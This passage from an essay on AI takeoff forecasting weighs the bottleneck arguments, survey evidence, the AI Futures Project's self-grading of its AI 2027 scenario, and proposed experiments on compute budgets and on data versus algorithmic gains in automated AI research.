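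Most takeoff modellers use Charles Jones's equation, but his bottleneck argument does not depend on it. Kwa and Tadepalli already include a version of the argument. Its weakness is that the work AI cannot yet do may soon be automated too, because AI keeps taking over new tasks. Chan and colleagues write that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress, so sceptics and modellers both have to guess.

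### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys of forecasters could provide independent evidence if the forecasters had formed their views without the models, but few surveys meet that condition. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, opens by citing economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If its participants knew those models, their answers would partly repeat the models' conclusions.

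METR surveyed AI users about their own work rather than takeoff. Respondents put the value of that work at 1.3 times its level without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain over working without AI more than tripled in the first year, but respondents expected it to grow by only half in the second. Kokotajlo's assumption that this gain doubles every five months would raise the multiple from 2 to about 6.3 in that second year. He was forecasting coding speed, which should rise faster than value, but the respondents clearly did not expect such rapid growth. Some of them had probably read the models, since they included METR staff.

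The AI academics surveyed in 2023 are a better control group because they answered before most takeoff models existed. Their much later dates are therefore more independent of the models, but they also reflect less expertise.

Some people who know the models well have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up progress. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and the AI Futures forecasters gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-times speedup they later accepted. These underestimates are some evidence against a general bias towards dramatic forecasts. They do not show whether the same people overestimate or underestimate how fast progress would be after full automation.

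### The grading of AI 2027

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in its *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate depended on which measures the team included and how it combined them.

The team was grading its own work, but it reported clear misses. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the team had greatly overestimated public attention to AI. AI's contribution to research also looked further behind the scenario than most other measures did, partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of that contribution at the scenario's start. After METR's assessment in November, Mowshowitz judged that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of the scenario.

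Neither grade tests the takeoff interval, because all the graded predictions concern the period before AI takes over coding, and the scenario places takeoff after that. A second scenario with identical events up to 2026 but a ten-year takeoff would have received the same grades, so the grades give a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two scenarios.

The grade is some evidence of the forecasters' judgement, because they described the approach to automation fairly well. But good judgement about trends that people can watch every month may not carry over to a process nobody has seen. Dividing the scenario's one-year takeoff by 0.8 to get fifteen months assumes that whatever slowed progress before automation will slow it equally afterwards.

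### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and would now learn more from experiments. They propose three kinds of experiment, none of which would inherit the flaws in historical estimates of r.

Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data and comparing the four results. If most of the improvement came from the data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely, since large numbers of automated researchers might find better algorithms without finding better data. An explosion would still be possible, because AI can also filter data, check it and create new training problems. If most of the improvement came from the algorithms, this objection would largely disappear.

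Another experiment would test the compute bottleneck directly by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Under a Cobb-Douglas equation with λ at 1, a group with a tenth of the computing power would progress 10^−γ times as fast, where γ is the weight on computing power. In Chan and colleagues' example, acceleration disappears when γ passes 0.28, the value at which that group would progress about half as fast. So if groups with a tenth of the budget progressed clearly more than half as fast, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would look more plausible. If they progressed only a fifth as fast, γ would be about two-thirds, and progress would slow down after automation unless r were above 3.

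A tenfold difference is still small compared with a software explosion, where the number of researchers per chip could rise a thousandfold. The groups could also borrow ideas from better-funded laboratories, which would make computing power look less important than it is.

The third proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a company could try thousands of ideas in small runs and save its large runs for the best, so a fixed stock of chips would slow its progress less. If they often don't, AI researchers would have to wait for experiments near the size of the largest models, however many of them there were. Only a handful of companies have enough computing power to run the largest of these tests.
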